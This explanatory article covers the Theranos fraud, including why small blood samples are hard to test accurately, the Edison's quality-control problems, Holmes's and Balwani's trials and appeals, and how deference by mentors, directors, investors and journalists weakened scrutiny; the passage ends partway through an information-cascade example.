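# Elizabeth Holmes and Theranos: how the founder was advised and praised, and whether deference weakened scrutiny of the blood tests

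## The company, its blood tests and how it ended

Theranos was an American company that claimed it could run a wide range of blood tests, quickly and cheaply, on a few drops of blood from a finger prick. Elizabeth Holmes founded it in 2003 as a 19-year-old student at Stanford and was its chief executive until 2018. She raised more than $700 million from investors. The technology could do only a small part of what she told them, and in January 2022 a federal jury in California convicted her of defrauding them.

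Her second in command was Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani. The two were a couple from 2004 to 2016. Balwani joined the company in 2009 and later became its president and chief operating officer. He oversaw the laboratory where Theranos tested patients' samples, and he handled relations with the retail chains Walgreens and Safeway. How the two divided authority beyond that was in dispute at both their trials, though Holmes admitted that "ultimately all roads" led to her. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which reviewed both trials, set out these roles in an opinion that is also a good short account of the evidence. (A court reviewing guilty verdicts does have little reason to dwell on the defence's side of the story.)

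### From drug companies to drugstores

Theranos first offered its technology to drug companies, which test volunteers' blood during trials of new medicines. These partnerships began in 2008 and 2009 as studies of how the technology performed, and they soured quickly. A Pfizer representative testified that Pfizer had no meaningful dealings with Theranos after 2008.

In 2010 Theranos agreed with Walgreens, the pharmacy chain, to test customers' blood in its stores on Theranos's own device. This was riskier than testing for drug trials, because a patient and a doctor may act on a pharmacy result that day, whereas researchers can compare trial data with other measurements. Theranos did not have to prove its tests to a regulator first, because it offered them as laboratory-developed tests. A single laboratory designs and uses such tests itself, and US regulators have mostly not reviewed them before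 use.

The public launch came in the autumn of 2013, when the company badly needed money. Its corporate controller, Han Spivey, testified that Theranos lost $57 million in 2012 and $92 million in 2013, with no revenue in either year. In November 2013 Balwani told Holmes that $15 million in cash remained. The company was spending up to $2 million a week, a rate at which the cash would last less than two months. Theranos sold shares to new investors late that year and again in 2014, and the later sale valued the company at about $9 billion. In June 2014 the business magazine *Fortune* put Holmes on its cover. Sen (2026) wrote in *Elizabeth Holmes’s Fortune cover star moment* that the magazine "anointed" her as a business titan. For 2015 Theranos reported total income of $1,944,948 to the tax authorities.

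In October 2015 John Carreyrou of the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Theranos ran most of its tests on other companies' machines. Late that year the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that inspects clinical laboratories, inspected Theranos's laboratory without notice and concluded that its failings put patients in "immediate jeopardy". Theranos later voided every patient result from its own device. A grand jury indicted Holmes and Balwani in June 2018, and the company dissolved that September.

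### Why a few drops are hard to test

In an ordinary blood test, a nurse draws blood from a vein into one or more tubes of several millilitres each. A drop from a fingerstick holds a few hundredths of a millilitre. Theranos collected these drops in a tiny vial it designed, the "nanotainer".

Every assay (a laboratory test for one substance) uses up some of the sample, so a laboratory with only a few drops soon runs out and may have no blood left to repeat a doubtful test. Commercial blood-testing machines also need more liquid than a few drops provide. Laboratories usually solve this by diluting the sample, which magnifies errors. Suppose a patient's blood contains 40 units of a substance and the machine can be wrong by 1 unit in either direction. Undiluted, the sample reads between 39 and 41, an error of at most 2.5%. Diluted tenfold, it contains 4 units and reads between 3 and 5. The laboratory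 multiplies by ten to undo the dilution and reports a figure between 30 and 50, an error of up to 25%. If the substance is scarce to begin with, dilution can push it below the level the machine can detect.

Blood from a finger also differs slightly from blood from a vein. Squeezing the fingertip forces out tissue fluid, the liquid that surrounds the body's cells, which dilutes the drop by an unmeasured amount that can vary from one drop to the next. Squeezing can also burst red blood cells. Adam Rosendorff, a former laboratory director at Theranos, testified that burst cells were more common in the company's fingerstick samples than in samples from a vein, and that their contents interfere with many measurements. Red cells hold potassium, for example, at more than twenty times the concentration in the surrounding fluid, so a little breakage can make a healthy person's potassium look dangerously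 high.

None of this rules out fingerstick testing, which people with diabetes have used for decades to check their blood sugar. Theranos claimed to have solved a harder problem, running a broad range of tests on a few drops of blood as accurately as a conventional laboratory.

### What the Edison could do

Theranos made the most progress on its chemistry, developing about 300 assays for small samples during Holmes's time, but it ran only twelve of them, or 4%, on the Edison. This miniaturized machine was the only Theranos device ever used on patients' samples. Newer devices, including one called the "minilab", were still in development. The laboratory ran its other tests on other companies' commercial analyzers, some of which Theranos had modified to accept small samples.

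Erika Cheung joined Theranos straight from college and worked there from October 2013 until about April 2014, running samples on the Edison. According to the Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *Erika Cheung Testimony & Transcripts*, she testified that the device handled one assay for one patient at a time. Six tests for each of twenty patients would therefore take 120 runs. She also said the laboratory sent some work to outside laboratories. Many Walgreens customers had blood drawn from a vein instead of a finger prick, and Walgreens cited the high share of venous draws as one reason for cutting the number of stores in the scheme.

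Part of Cheung's job was quality control, which means testing a sample of known value to check that a machine is accurate before the laboratory uses it on patients. Say the control sample contains 100 units and the laboratory accepts readings from 90 to 110. A reading of 104 passes, but one of 118 fails. The laboratory should then hold back patients' results from that machine until someone has found the cause, such as a spoiled chemical or poor calibration, fixed it and run the control again.

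Good machines also fail now and then, because laboratories often set the limits so that chance alone puts about one run in twenty outside them. Cheung put the failure rate on the Edison system at one in four. In the example, the readings have a standard deviation (a measure of scatter) of about 5 units on a machine that fails one time in twenty, and about 8.7 on a machine that fails one time in four. Running the control again until it passes does not reduce that scatter. If the errors vary at random from run to run, a patient whose true value is 100 will get a result more than 10 units out about a quarter of the time on the second machine, even if it passed its check that morning.

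Cheung had a similar worry. Theranos did not use a device on patients after it failed quality control, but she thought switching to another device left the underlying fault in place. Under cross-examination, she agreed that control samples are not patients' samples and that an unresolved failure stopped results from going out. Both points are fair, but neither rules out a fault shared by all the devices.

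In 2016 Holmes hired Kingshuk Das as laboratory director to respond to the CMS inspectors. Theranos's own laboratory reviewed its quality-control data for 2014 and 2015 and concluded that every test it had reported from the Edison may have affected patients. Das judged the device unsuitable for clinical use.

### Verdicts, sentences and appeals

Holmes and Balwani faced the same charges, but Judge Edward Davila separated their trials because Holmes alleged that Balwani had abused her during their relationship, an allegation he denies. Her trial took place in late 2021 and his in early 2022, and each lasted nearly four months.

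| Charge | Holmes | Balwani |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy to defraud investors | Guilty | Guilty |
| Wire fraud, three investors who bought in late 2013 | No verdict | Guilty |
| Wire fraud, three investors who bought in 2014 | Guilty | Guilty |
| Conspiracy to defraud patients | Not guilty | Guilty |
| Wire fraud, patients (four counts) | Not guilty on three; prosecutors dropped one | Guilty |

Holmes's acquittals on the patient counts did not establish that the tests worked. One patient testified that a Theranos test wrongly showed she was HIV-positive, and another that she received incorrect results about her pregnancy. But the charge was that the defendants had schemed to defraud patients, and the evidence of that was more direct against Balwani. It linked him to the transmission of the wrong results and to the purchase of advertisements for the company's testing centres in Arizona.

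Davila sentenced Holmes to 135 months in prison and Balwani to 155, and ordered them jointly to repay $452 million. Most of that was for twelve investors, and the remaining $54.5 million was for Safeway and Walgreens.

On appeal, Holmes and Balwani argued that former Theranos employees had given expert scientific opinions while testifying as ordinary witnesses, without the scrutiny that courts apply to experts. Nguyen (2025), writing for a three-judge panel in *USA v. Holmes*, agreed that parts of the testimony from Das, Rosendorff and a third laboratory director, Mark Pandori, were expert opinion. She held that the error was harmless because all three would have qualified as experts, and the panel affirmed the convictions, sentences and repayment order in February 2025. The Ninth Circuit issued an amended opinion with the same result in December 2025 and refused Balwani a rehearing.

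Balwani then petitioned the U.S. Supreme Court. The docket in *Ramesh Sunny Balwani, Petitioner v. United States* (2026), No. 25-1330, shows that he filed on 21 May 2026, that the government waived its right to respond, and that the justices were due to consider the petition on 28 September. They have since declined to hear the case, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*, which gives his sentence as nearly 13 years.

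Holmes has had more success with the length of her sentence, which Davila cut from 135 months to 123 in March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Theranos Fraudster Elizabeth Holmes' Sentence Reduced by 1 Year*, which reprints much of the ruling, shows that the ground was narrow. A change to the federal sentencing guidelines had lowered the range for offenders who "did not personally cause substantial financial hardship". Prosecutors said that losses of more than $450 million must count as hardship. Davila held that hardship depended on each victim's own finances, and neither the prosecutors nor the probation office could identify an investor who had suffered it. The investors had all declared, when they bought their shares, that they could afford to lose their whole investment.

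She has also asked President Donald Trump to commute her sentence, a request that became public in January 2026. She was still serving the sentence that autumn. Lindsay (2026) reported in *Elizabeth Holmes to Be Released From Prison and Sent to Halfway House* that officials had told Holmes's victims to expect her transfer on 23 August 2027 to the Austin Transitional Center in Del Valle, Texas, a supervised residence where she would serve the rest of her term. Lewis (2026), in *Elizabeth Holmes*, gives her projected release date as 22 February 2030.

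Holmes maintains she is innocent. Prosecutors told Davila in 2026 that she still had not accepted responsibility, and he replied that he had taken this into account when he first sentenced her. In *You Can See Everything*, a documentary that reached cinemas in October 2026, she says, "I’ve never tried to deceive anyone." The film follows her through the 34 days before she entered prison in May 2023.

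### Deference, feedback and four explanations

Theranos sold tests to the public for about two years before outsiders exposed the problems, and it had been making claims to business partners for longer. The idea of deference helps in asking why nobody stopped it sooner. Deference means accepting a person's claim because of who they are, or who vouches for them, without examining the evidence. For example, an investor defers by buying shares because a former secretary of state sits on the board, without ever asking to see a comparison with a conventional laboratory.

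In a feedback loop, information about results reaches the people in charge, who believe it and change what they do. Quality control is a small example. A technician notices that the control sample reads 118, and the laboratory holds back results until someone has fixed the machine. The loop can break at any point. The technician may say nothing, the manager may blame the technician for the reading, or everyone may accept the reading and carry on anyway.

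There are four competing explanations, which can overlap. One is that the people around Holmes deferred to her and to each other, and accepted reputation in place of evidence. Another is that Holmes and Balwani deceived people who did ask questions, with lies, false documents and staged demonstrations. A third is that investors and business partners had the means to check and chose not to. Holmes's own explanation is that she believed in the technology because the scientists and other experts she relied on told her it worked.

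## What mentors, investors, directors and the press told the founder

If deference explains why Holmes's claims went unchecked, it should show in what people said to her and about her. Some of this was advice, but much more was praise, usually given to journalists. Praise alone is weak evidence of deference, because a person can admire a founder and still have examined her machine closely. So it matters what each admirer had seen by the time they spoke.

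### Two professors and a skin patch

Holmes did not start with a blood-testing machine. As a Stanford student she wanted to make a patch, worn on the skin, that would detect an infection and release an antibiotic. She took the idea to Phyllis Gardner, a professor of medicine who had also worked in the drug industry. Gardner told Refinery29 (2019) that she had answered, "Oh, that's a lovely idea, but it won't work." Her reason was the dose: as Business Insider reported it, patients need more of these antibiotics than a patch can deliver. Holmes came back with the same idea, and Gardner said no again and suggested that she find other mentors. (Refinery29 dates the first meeting to 2002 but also makes Holmes a 19-year-old sophomore at the time, which would put it in 2003.)

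Channing Robertson, her chemical engineering professor, reacted very differently to a similar patch, by his account in the *Fortune* cover story *This CEO is out for blood* (Parloff, 2014). Holmes had taken his seminar on drug-delivery devices as a freshman and worked in his laboratory. In the autumn of 2003 she showed him a patent application for a patch that would give a drug, measure its effect in the blood and adjust the dose. Robertson was annoyed with himself because he had consulted in the field for 30 years and never thought to combine measurement and delivery.

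He was cautious at first and asked Holmes why she wanted to start a company before finishing her degree. She said she wanted to create a whole new technology that would help people everywhere, and that won him over. He told Parloff he realized that he could have been "looking into the eyes of a Steve Jobs or a Bill Gates".

Gardner had asked whether a patch could carry enough of the drug, and Robertson was struck that nobody had thought of the idea. Both reactions could be reasonable, but only Gardner's addressed whether the patch would work. Carreyrou said in Nautilus' *Does Theranos Mark the Peak of the Silicon Valley Bubble?* (2018) that Holmes and her co-founder soon dropped the patch because it was close to science fiction. They turned to a blood-testing device inspired by the meters that people with diabetes use.

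Gardner's early warning is limited evidence about fingerstick testing because she was objecting to the patch, and she acknowledged to The Chronicle of Higher Education that Holmes ended up pursuing a different idea. But most of the Stanford professors Holmes approached told her that a few drops from a fingertip could not yield so much data, according to KQED's summary of an article by Nick Bilton in *Vanity Fair*.

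Robertson stayed, and went with her to some of her pitches to venture capital firms. Carreyrou thinks his presence gave a teenager her first credibility. He served as an unpaid director, became a paid consultant in 2009 and joined the staff in June 2013, giving up two endowed chairs. The London Review of Books, reviewing Carreyrou's book *Bad Blood*, says he was paid $500,000 a year as a consultant and compared mentoring her to "teaching Einstein". When he first vouched for her, he knew her as a gifted student and had seen a patent application. By the time he made the Jobs comparison to *Fortune*, he was her employee, with an office about 20 yards from hers.

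### The first investors, and Ellison's advice

Tim Draper, a well-known venture capitalist, wrote the first cheque. He was a neighbour of the Holmes family, and his daughter Jesse was a childhood friend of Elizabeth's. Carreyrou says in On the Media's *The Trial of Elizabeth Holmes* that the cheque was for $1 million, while Fortune (2018) reports that Draper led the first round with $500,000. Victor Palmieri, a retired businessman and friend of her father's, also invested, as did the wealthy family of some Stanford classmates.

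Backing an untested idea at that stage was not odd. Early investors expect most startups to fail, and Carreyrou does not count Draper among the people Holmes defrauded. It is harder to explain why Draper kept praising the company for so long. In 2016 he was "behind that company 100 percent", according to Business Insider's *Blood-testing 'vampires' want to take down Theranos, says investor Tim Draper*. In May 2018, two months after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, had charged Holmes with fraud, he still called Theranos "a great technology" and blamed the reporter who had gone after her "like a badger".

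Investors who knew the field were harder to impress. MedVenture Associates, which specialized in medical technology, had invested in Abaxis, the maker of a semi-portable analyzer that could run about 30 common chemistry tests on a small sample. MedVenture's partners asked Holmes how her device would differ. According to Carreyrou, she did not know that Abaxis had such a device, grew defensive, and walked out after about an hour. If his account is right, experts alerted her early to the problems she would need to solve.

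Donald Lucas had made his name in software, where he groomed Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison and helped take the company public. Holmes met him through a college friend of her father's, according to CNN (2018), which cites the *New York Times*. Lucas was in his late seventies when he agreed to invest and chair the board, and he introduced her to other investors. Xconomy's *Inside the House of Lies at Theranos* (2019) quotes Carreyrou's line that he "doted on Elizabeth" and describes him treating her like a granddaughter. Another director, Avie Tevanian, raised concerns about the product, and Lucas asked him to resign.

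The press noticed Holmes early, too. In June 2006 the business magazine *Inc.* put her on a list of promising people under 30, with a headline calling her a lifesaver. The line below it read that she "just might end up saving hundreds of thousands of lives". Discoveries in Health Policy (2014) lists the piece among the first coverage of the company. Theranos was then working on a microfluidic system, which moves tiny volumes of liquid through very fine channels. Holmes abandoned it in late 2007 and only then turned to the design that became the Edison.

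The most specific advice anyone has reported came from Ellison, who invested in Theranos and advised Holmes in its early years. She was close enough to him to call him "Uncle Larry", according to Carreyrou, whom the Los Angeles Times' *New Tesla Director Is a Friend of Elon Musk* (2018) cites. In an interview with Vox, Carreyrou said that Ellison's programmers used to tell him a product was not feasible or could not be ready on time. Ellison pushed them to deliver and ignored the complaints, and he told Holmes to do the same. Hoffman, in *Theranos*, quotes the passage, along with Carreyrou's verdict that it was "terrible advice". (Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, had invited Holmes to speak to his Stanford class in 2015.)

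If Ellison said this, he was telling her to deliberately cut off feedback. That had more or less worked for him. Carreyrou told Knowledge at Wharton that Oracle shipped early software full of bugs and in effect had its customers find them. Customers complain when a database crashes, but patients usually don't know when a potassium result is wrong, so a blood-testing company that overrides its own staff loses most of its warning of errors.

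The report is second-hand, however. The quoted passage doesn't give the date of the conversation or the name of the person who described it to Carreyrou, and Holmes never gave him an interview. Founders also ignore a lot of the advice they hear, so only evidence from inside the company could show that she followed this advice.

### George Shultz and the directors he brought

Holmes later told *Fortune* that by 2011 she had decided that changing health care would take the help of great strategists. That July she got an introduction to George Shultz, a former secretary of state, treasury and labor, at the Hoover Institution, a Stanford think tank. *A singular board at Theranos* (Parloff, 2014) reports that they had scheduled ten minutes but met for two and a half hours. Shultz was impressed by what the technology could do for health care and by her "purity of motivation". He joined the board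 the same month, and Holmes said in 2014 that they had met at least once a week ever since.

Nearly all the other outside directors of 2014 came to Theranos through him:

- William Perry, a former secretary of defense
- Henry Kissinger, a former secretary of state
- Sam Nunn and Bill Frist, former senators
- Gary Roughead, a retired admiral
- James Mattis, a retired Marine general
- Richard Kovacevich, a former head of the bank Wells Fargo
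- Riley Bechtel, a former head of the engineering company Bechtel

Frist had been a heart surgeon. When Carreyrou began his reporting, he found one other director with a medical background, William Foege, a former head of the Centers for Disease Control. Neither man was an expert in laboratory testing. Carreyrou also thinks that shares worth millions of dollars were part of the attraction of joining the board.

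Theranos's technology was unfinished when Shultz met Holmes. In sworn testimony from July 2017, published as the SEC's *In the Matter of Theranos, Inc* (2017), Holmes said that in 2010 an older device could run "tens of tests" of a single type. The newer one, meant to run many types, was "absolutely" still in development. Shultz later testified that it had not occurred to him to probe whether the technology worked. MedCity News concluded from Shultz's and Roughead's depositions that the directors were not equipped to understand the science and that management did not try to teach them.

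The directors mostly admired Holmes herself, or the uses a working device would have. Kissinger told *USA Today* in 2014 that her determination and intellect had "turned me from a mild skeptic to an enthusiast", which is about as clear a statement of deference as anyone on the board made. Roughead gave more practical reasons in a deposition that Good Morning America reported, explaining that many Navy ships sail without a medical officer and that quick blood results would help their crews. Mattis saw a similar use on the battlefield. Both men were right about the need, but that is no evidence that the Edison could meet it.

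When Mattis praised Holmes to *Fortune* in 2014, he also did not know that Theranos was using other companies' machines. He testified that he and other directors were surprised to learn this in 2015, Dark Daily reports.

Much less is known about what the directors advised her to do. Shultz saw her every week, but almost none of his advice has become public. Kissinger and other directors thought she was working too hard, and he tried to find her dates, which is one of the few private interventions on record.

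### The advertising agency

Before Theranos opened its first centre in a Walgreens store in September 2013, Holmes hired Chiat\Day, the advertising agency behind Apple's best-known campaigns. According to Carreyrou, she met the agency on Wednesdays because Jobs had done so. The retainer later rose from $6 million to $11 million.

Carreyrou dates Holmes's black turtleneck to 2006 or 2007, years before Chiat\Day worked for Theranos, so the agency did not start her imitation of Steve Jobs. Two members of the Chiat\Day team, Stan Fiorito and Mike Peditto, described their work to ABC News for its podcast *The Dropout*, and *Good Morning America* published their account. They designed the website and the material for Walgreens stores, with close portraits of patients and pictures of a single tiny drop of blood. One advertisement showed a wide-eyed child above the words "Goodbye, Big, Bad Needle".

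Their account also contains the soundest advice the company is known to have received before 2014. Theranos wanted to advertise results within four hours and hundreds of tests from one drop. Peditto recalled telling its managers that each claim "has to be true at the time of publication", and that being able to do it in five years was not enough. The agency treated much of what Theranos wanted to publish as puffery, the trade's word for boasting, and toned it down. For example, it changed "one single drop" to "one tiny drop", which sounds as if it specifies how much blood the test needs but, unlike the original, doesn't.

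The agency learned other things that should have worried it. Peditto asked where the Arizona laboratory was and heard that Theranos had not built it yet. The company was sending Arizona patients' samples to Palo Alto by FedEx. Fiorito said that Balwani became almost angry when the team pressed him about the technology. Fiorito half seriously wondered whether Theranos was a front for the government. But the agency kept the client, and its edits made the advertisements easier to defend but did not improve the tests.

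Holmes also commissioned films from Errol Morris, an Academy Award-winning documentary maker, who told her on set, "I'm a fan." Customers talked about their fear of needles in some of the films, and in one Holmes looked into the camera and spoke of a basic human right to information about one's own body.

### The *Fortune* profile and its correction

National coverage began in 2013 with a friendly interview by an opinion writer at the *Wall Street Journal*, the newspaper whose reporter would later expose the company. A piece in *Wired* followed early in 2014. The story that made her famous was Roger Parloff's in *Fortune* that June, and it shows particularly well who was praising her and on what basis. Besides Robertson, Parloff quoted these people:

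| Speaker | Tie to Theranos | What they praised | What they had to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry Kissinger | Director | "Iron will"; "like a monk" | Knowing her as a director |
| James Mattis | Director | Her wish to do good, and her leadership | Knowing her since 2011 |
| Mark Laret, head of UCSF Medical Center | His hospital group was working with Theranos | "The true transformation of health care" | "What he's seen so far", in Parloff's words |
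| David Helfet, surgeon at a New York hospital | Theranos had invited him onto its medical advisory board | "It's real data" | Validation studies that Theranos had given him |

Helfet at first took the claims for "snake oil and mirrors", but he asked for evidence and changed his mind after reading a large amount of it, so his support was not simply deference. All of that evidence came from Theranos, though, and someone in his position could be thorough and still be wrong if the company chose what he read.

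Parloff did quote a sceptic, Richard Bender, a cancer specialist who advised the laboratory company Quest Diagnostics. Bender complained that nobody outside Theranos knew what it was measuring or how. Readers could easily discount this because Quest was a competitor. Holmes replied that Theranos did not need to publish studies in scientific journals because it used the same basic chemistry as other laboratories. That was a poor answer, because diluting a few drops of blood magnifies the errors of ordinary chemistry.

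Parloff spent four days at the company. He had his finger pricked, toured the factory and saw the analyzers, which looked like large desktop computers. Holmes would not explain how they worked or let anyone photograph them. He reported that Theranos offered more than 200 tests without a syringe and bought no analyzers from other companies. Balwani testified in 2017 that Theranos had been buying other companies' analyzers since 2010.

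On the day of Carreyrou's first report in October 2015, Parloff wrote in *Are the Wall Street Journal's allegations about Theranos true?* that he found it "deeply disturbing". Two months later he published a correction, *How Theranos Misled Me* (Parloff, 2015). He traced his error to the company's online menu, which grew from about 100 tests to 214 during his research. He had assumed that Theranos could run every test on the menu on its own small device, because as far as he could tell it had never revealed that it used ordinary analyzers for patients. The company had shown him what looked like validation studies for scores of tests, but he admitted, "I lacked the expertise to assess their significance".

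Parloff had also missed a warning. By May 2014 he had heard of customers who went to a Theranos centre expecting a finger prick and had blood drawn from a vein instead. When he asked Holmes why, she said the company was growing and used venous draws to help it handle the volume of samples. Parloff could not see how venous draws would help, and when he asked again, he was told that the matter involved trade secrets. He left the exchange out of his profile of Holmes.

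Parloff concluded that Holmes had misled him on purpose without quite lying, and that he was partly to blame for not pressing her. When he asked in late 2015 how many tests Theranos had really been running, the company replied that it "could perform" more than 200 with its own technology. The claim had some basis, since Theranos had developed far more small-sample assays than it ever ran on the Edison, but the words "could perform" hid the difference.

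### Covers, prizes and official visits

After June 2014 the praise came from people with less and less direct knowledge. *Forbes*, *Bloomberg Businessweek* and *Inc.* also put her on their covers, and the *Inc.* cover called her "The Next Steve Jobs". In December, Fortune (2014) ran a second admiring article, which described her as "unlike anyone Silicon Valley has seen before". *Time* listed her among the 100 most influential people of 2015, and Pepperdine University gave her an honorary doctorate.

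Vivek Wadhwa, an academic who wrote on entrepreneurship, told the *San Jose Mercury News* in 2014 that Holmes had "built a great technology". In May 2016 he co-wrote an opinion article that criticized Theranos and urged readers to question founders who attract too much hype. Tobak (2016), in *After the Theranos Mess, Can We Finally Quit Idolizing Entrepreneurs?*, compared the two statements and accused Wadhwa of hypocrisy. That may have been fair, or Wadhwa may have changed his mind when the facts came out, as many people did. The first statement is more troubling, because he was vouching for technology that very few people outside the company had been able to examine.

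In July 2015 Joe Biden, then vice president, toured Theranos's plant in Newark, California, and called it a "laboratory of the future". A former employee who says she was there that day told ABC News that the company had cleared out a microbiology office, repainted it and filled it with devices for the visit. At a conference that September, former president Bill Clinton interviewed Holmes on stage and told the audience, "Don't worry about the future, we're in good hands."

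Not every journalist deferred to Holmes. Kara Swisher, a technology journalist, refused when Holmes asked for a place on stage at one of Swisher's events, and remembers wondering whether the product worked. Ken Auletta's *New Yorker* profile of December 2014 was admiring, but he noted that laboratories like hers largely police themselves. He also quoted her description of the process, in which "a chemistry is performed so that a chemical reaction occurs". That was enough to make Adam Clapper, a pathologist in Missouri, write a sceptical post on his blog. The responses he received led him to call Carreyrou.

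Most coverage gave experts less information to assess. Reporters repeated Holmes's founding story "sometimes beat for beat", as Bilton wrote in RealClearHealth's *The Secret Culprit in the Theranos Mess* (2016). Carreyrou, who covered health care, said at Stanford in 2018 that earlier journalists had accepted her picture of herself as the heir to Steve Jobs and so wrote about her as a technology founder (Waikar, 2018). A health reporter is more likely to ask how the test results compare with those of an ordinary laboratory.

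Gardner had been telling people for years that Holmes's claims could not be true. "I felt like they thought I was going crazy," she told the *Chronicle*. When she learned that Harvard Medical School had named Holmes to its Board of Fellows, on which Gardner also sat, she called the staff who arranged the meetings to object, but they told her it was too late. The two women sat across the table from each other at the first meeting, on 15 October 2015, the day the *Journal* published Carreyrou's report, which quoted Gardner.

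During that trip Holmes took calls from advisers in what Vanity Fair (2016) calls the company's war room. They settled on a television interview with Jim Cramer, a CNBC host she was already friendly with. Less than four weeks later, *Glamour* magazine honoured her at its Women of the Year awards in New York.

### How people know what she was told

The praise is well documented because journalists printed it at the time, but there is little record of the advice from then. Robertson described his 2003 conversation with Holmes more than ten years later, while she was paying him. Gardner first spoke publicly in 2015, when the company was in trouble, and gave her fullest accounts after it collapsed. Neither had much reason to remember any uncertainty they felt at the time.

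For Lucas and Ellison the main source is Carreyrou's book, which draws on more than sixty people who had worked at Theranos, some of them unnamed. Staff can report what Holmes repeated to them or what they overheard, but few would have been in the room when she talked with an investor. The directors' depositions date from 2017, when investors were suing and the directors had their own conduct to defend. Holmes's SEC testimony is first-hand, but many of the names are blacked out in the published transcript, including those of most of the colleagues she said would know how well the devices worked.

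The known advice probably makes Holmes's circle look more critical than it was. Since 2015, people who warned her in private have had more reason to come forward than people who told her to ignore the doubters.

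## The view that deference and prestige replaced checking

Most people who praised Holmes had never seen the Edison's results compared with those of an ordinary laboratory. On the deference view, this is the main reason Theranos lasted as long as it did.

Carreyrou holds a version of this view. Waikar reports that at Stanford in 2018 he called the board "make-believe", because Holmes controlled the votes, and said it "took her at her word". He also blamed the Silicon Valley myth of the brilliant founder who "sees around corners and can never be wrong". But he does not think deference explains everything, since he has always described Theranos as a fraud as well.

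### The chain of trust

The argument has four steps:

1. A few eminent people came to trust Holmes after meeting her.
2. Other people trusted her because the eminent people did.
3. Nobody in this chain had compared the device with an accepted method.
4. So many admired people had vouched for her that anyone who doubted the device seemed ignorant, and doubters kept quiet.

The first two steps are easy to document for Robertson, Shultz and the directors Shultz brought in. Those directors met Holmes and formed their own opinions of her, but they learned little about the machine that way. Pfizer had studied the technology but lost interest years before most of the famous directors joined.

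Mattis testified that he had asked Holmes why she wanted him on the board when he was "not a medical person", according to Directors & Boards' *What's in a Name?*. She replied that she wanted his help building elite teams and a corporate culture. His question was sensible and her answer was a plausible one to give a general, but it meant that he could do what she asked without ever learning how the blood tests worked. The magazine concludes that Theranos wanted influence from its directors, not guidance. Of the twelve directors, it counts seven with military or legislative backgrounds and two with medical ones.

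Accounts of Theranos often leave out Frist and Foege. Levine (2022), in *As Theranos Proceedings Continue, Here's What Private Company Boards Can Learn*, an article for the American association of corporate directors, describes a board "devoid of health care or life science experience", which is wrong because both men were doctors. The mistake matters because the two may have reassured the other directors, who could suppose that a doctor would have noticed a problem. Levine's description of directors "enthralled" by Holmes's style and vision is better supported. He adds that she allegedly resisted bringing in independent advisers on the grounds that the technology was secret, and he thinks that visiting the laboratories or the places where Theranos tested customers could have alerted the directors to problems.

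The idea that praise silenced the doubters has less support. Gardner felt the pressure, but she was outside the company and kept talking. The boldest claim about the board comes from Ibi Eso, who runs a British firm that advises boards. In Mondaq's *An Epic Tale* (2019), Eso writes that no director dared to ask hard questions for fear of seeming "either stupid or a troublemaker", but quotes no director who felt that way.

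Anand Narasimhan and Nancy Lane of the Swiss business school IMD offer an explanation that doesn't depend on fear. They argue that groups talk about what their members already know, such as past achievements and mutual friends, and avoid what they don't know (IMD 2018). By this account, a board of former statesmen would have had lively discussions about strategy and very few about assays. Narasimhan and Lane present this as speculation about Theranos, since they had not interviewed its directors.

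### What two directors said under oath

Two of the directors testified on this point under oath in the spring of 2017, during a Delaware lawsuit brought by the investment firm Partner Fund Management. The firm accused Theranos officials of misrepresenting the company's performance and technology to raise $96 million. Laster, a judge of the Delaware court, writes that the investors sued in October 2016 and named some of the directors and officers as well as the company. The parties settled on 1 May 2017. The court later unsealed excerpts from 22 depositions (interviews that lawyers conduct under oath before a trial) at the *Wall Street Journal*'s request.

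Shultz said in his deposition on 4 April that he had assumed Theranos ran its tests on its own technology. "I didn't probe into it," he said, in the excerpt that Bloomberg published. "It didn't occur to me."

Roughead, who had been the US Navy's most senior officer, gave his on 24 March. He said he knew that Theranos sometimes used other companies' machines, but he learned how extensively only from the press. Even then he did not go to Holmes and "ask her directly" whether the testing system was viable. (Axios' *Court documents show lack of response from Theranos board* (2017) has both men believing that every test ran on Theranos's own technology, which is a little stronger than Bloomberg's account of Roughead.)

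Both men were still directors when the concerns of employees and regulators became public, according to KFF Health News' *Former Theranos Directors Did Not Follow Up On Public Allegations* (2017). By 20 March 2017, 17 months after Carreyrou's first report, Theranos had not commissioned an outside investigation into its technology or whether it had misled investors.

Shultz's answer is a clear example of deference, because he did not notice that he was taking the claim on trust. Roughead's inaction is harder to explain as an assumption, because by then a newspaper had raised the question. Lamm (2017), a governance lawyer, infers in the blog post *Ducks and monkeys* that the two men thought it was not their job to ask without some proof that the concerns were valid. If so, they were mistaken, because directors would usually get that proof by asking.

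These are excerpts, and a Theranos spokeswoman complained that they misrepresented the record. Pleading ignorance is also the safest defense for a director when investors allege fraud. But admitting that you never asked invites a charge of negligence, so the two men had little reason to invent that part.

Neither man mentions a fear of looking foolish in his published testimony. Someone who keeps quiet out of fear has at least thought of the question. Shultz said he had not thought of it, so his answer fits Narasimhan and Lane's explanation better than Eso's.

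An earlier episode supports the same conclusion. Carreyrou said in his Stanford talk that before Holmes had tightened her voting control, two would-be whistleblowers told the board she had exaggerated her revenue projections. The directors considered replacing her with an experienced executive, until she talked them out of it. So Theranos directors could challenge her, at least briefly, when someone brought them specific evidence on a subject they understood. The investors and executives on the early board understood revenue, but most of the later directors did not understand laboratory accuracy.

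### How ten endorsements can be worth two

Holmes's admirers need not have been foolish, because sensible people can end up endorsing something that does not work. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch published an economic model of how this happens in 1992, and Banerjee published a similar one the same year. In an information cascade, each person follows earlier decisions and ignores their own evidence, so later endorsements add no information.

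Suppose several judges must decide, one after another, whether to endorse a blood-testing device. They start with even odds that it works. Each judge privately sees one piece of evidence, which is favourable 70% of the time if the device works and 30% of the time if it is useless. Judges can see earlier decisions but not the evidence behind them. If a judge's own evidence and what they infer from earlier decisions balance exactly, they follow their own evidence.

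Ada goes first. Her evidence is favourable, so she puts the chance that the device works at 70% and endorses it. Ben can infer from her endorsement that her evidence was favourable. If his were unfavourable, the two would cancel and leave even odds, so he would follow his own evidence and decline. When Ben endorses the device, everyone therefore knows that his evidence was favourable too. Each favourable piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, so two turn even odds into 49 to 9, a probability of about 84%.

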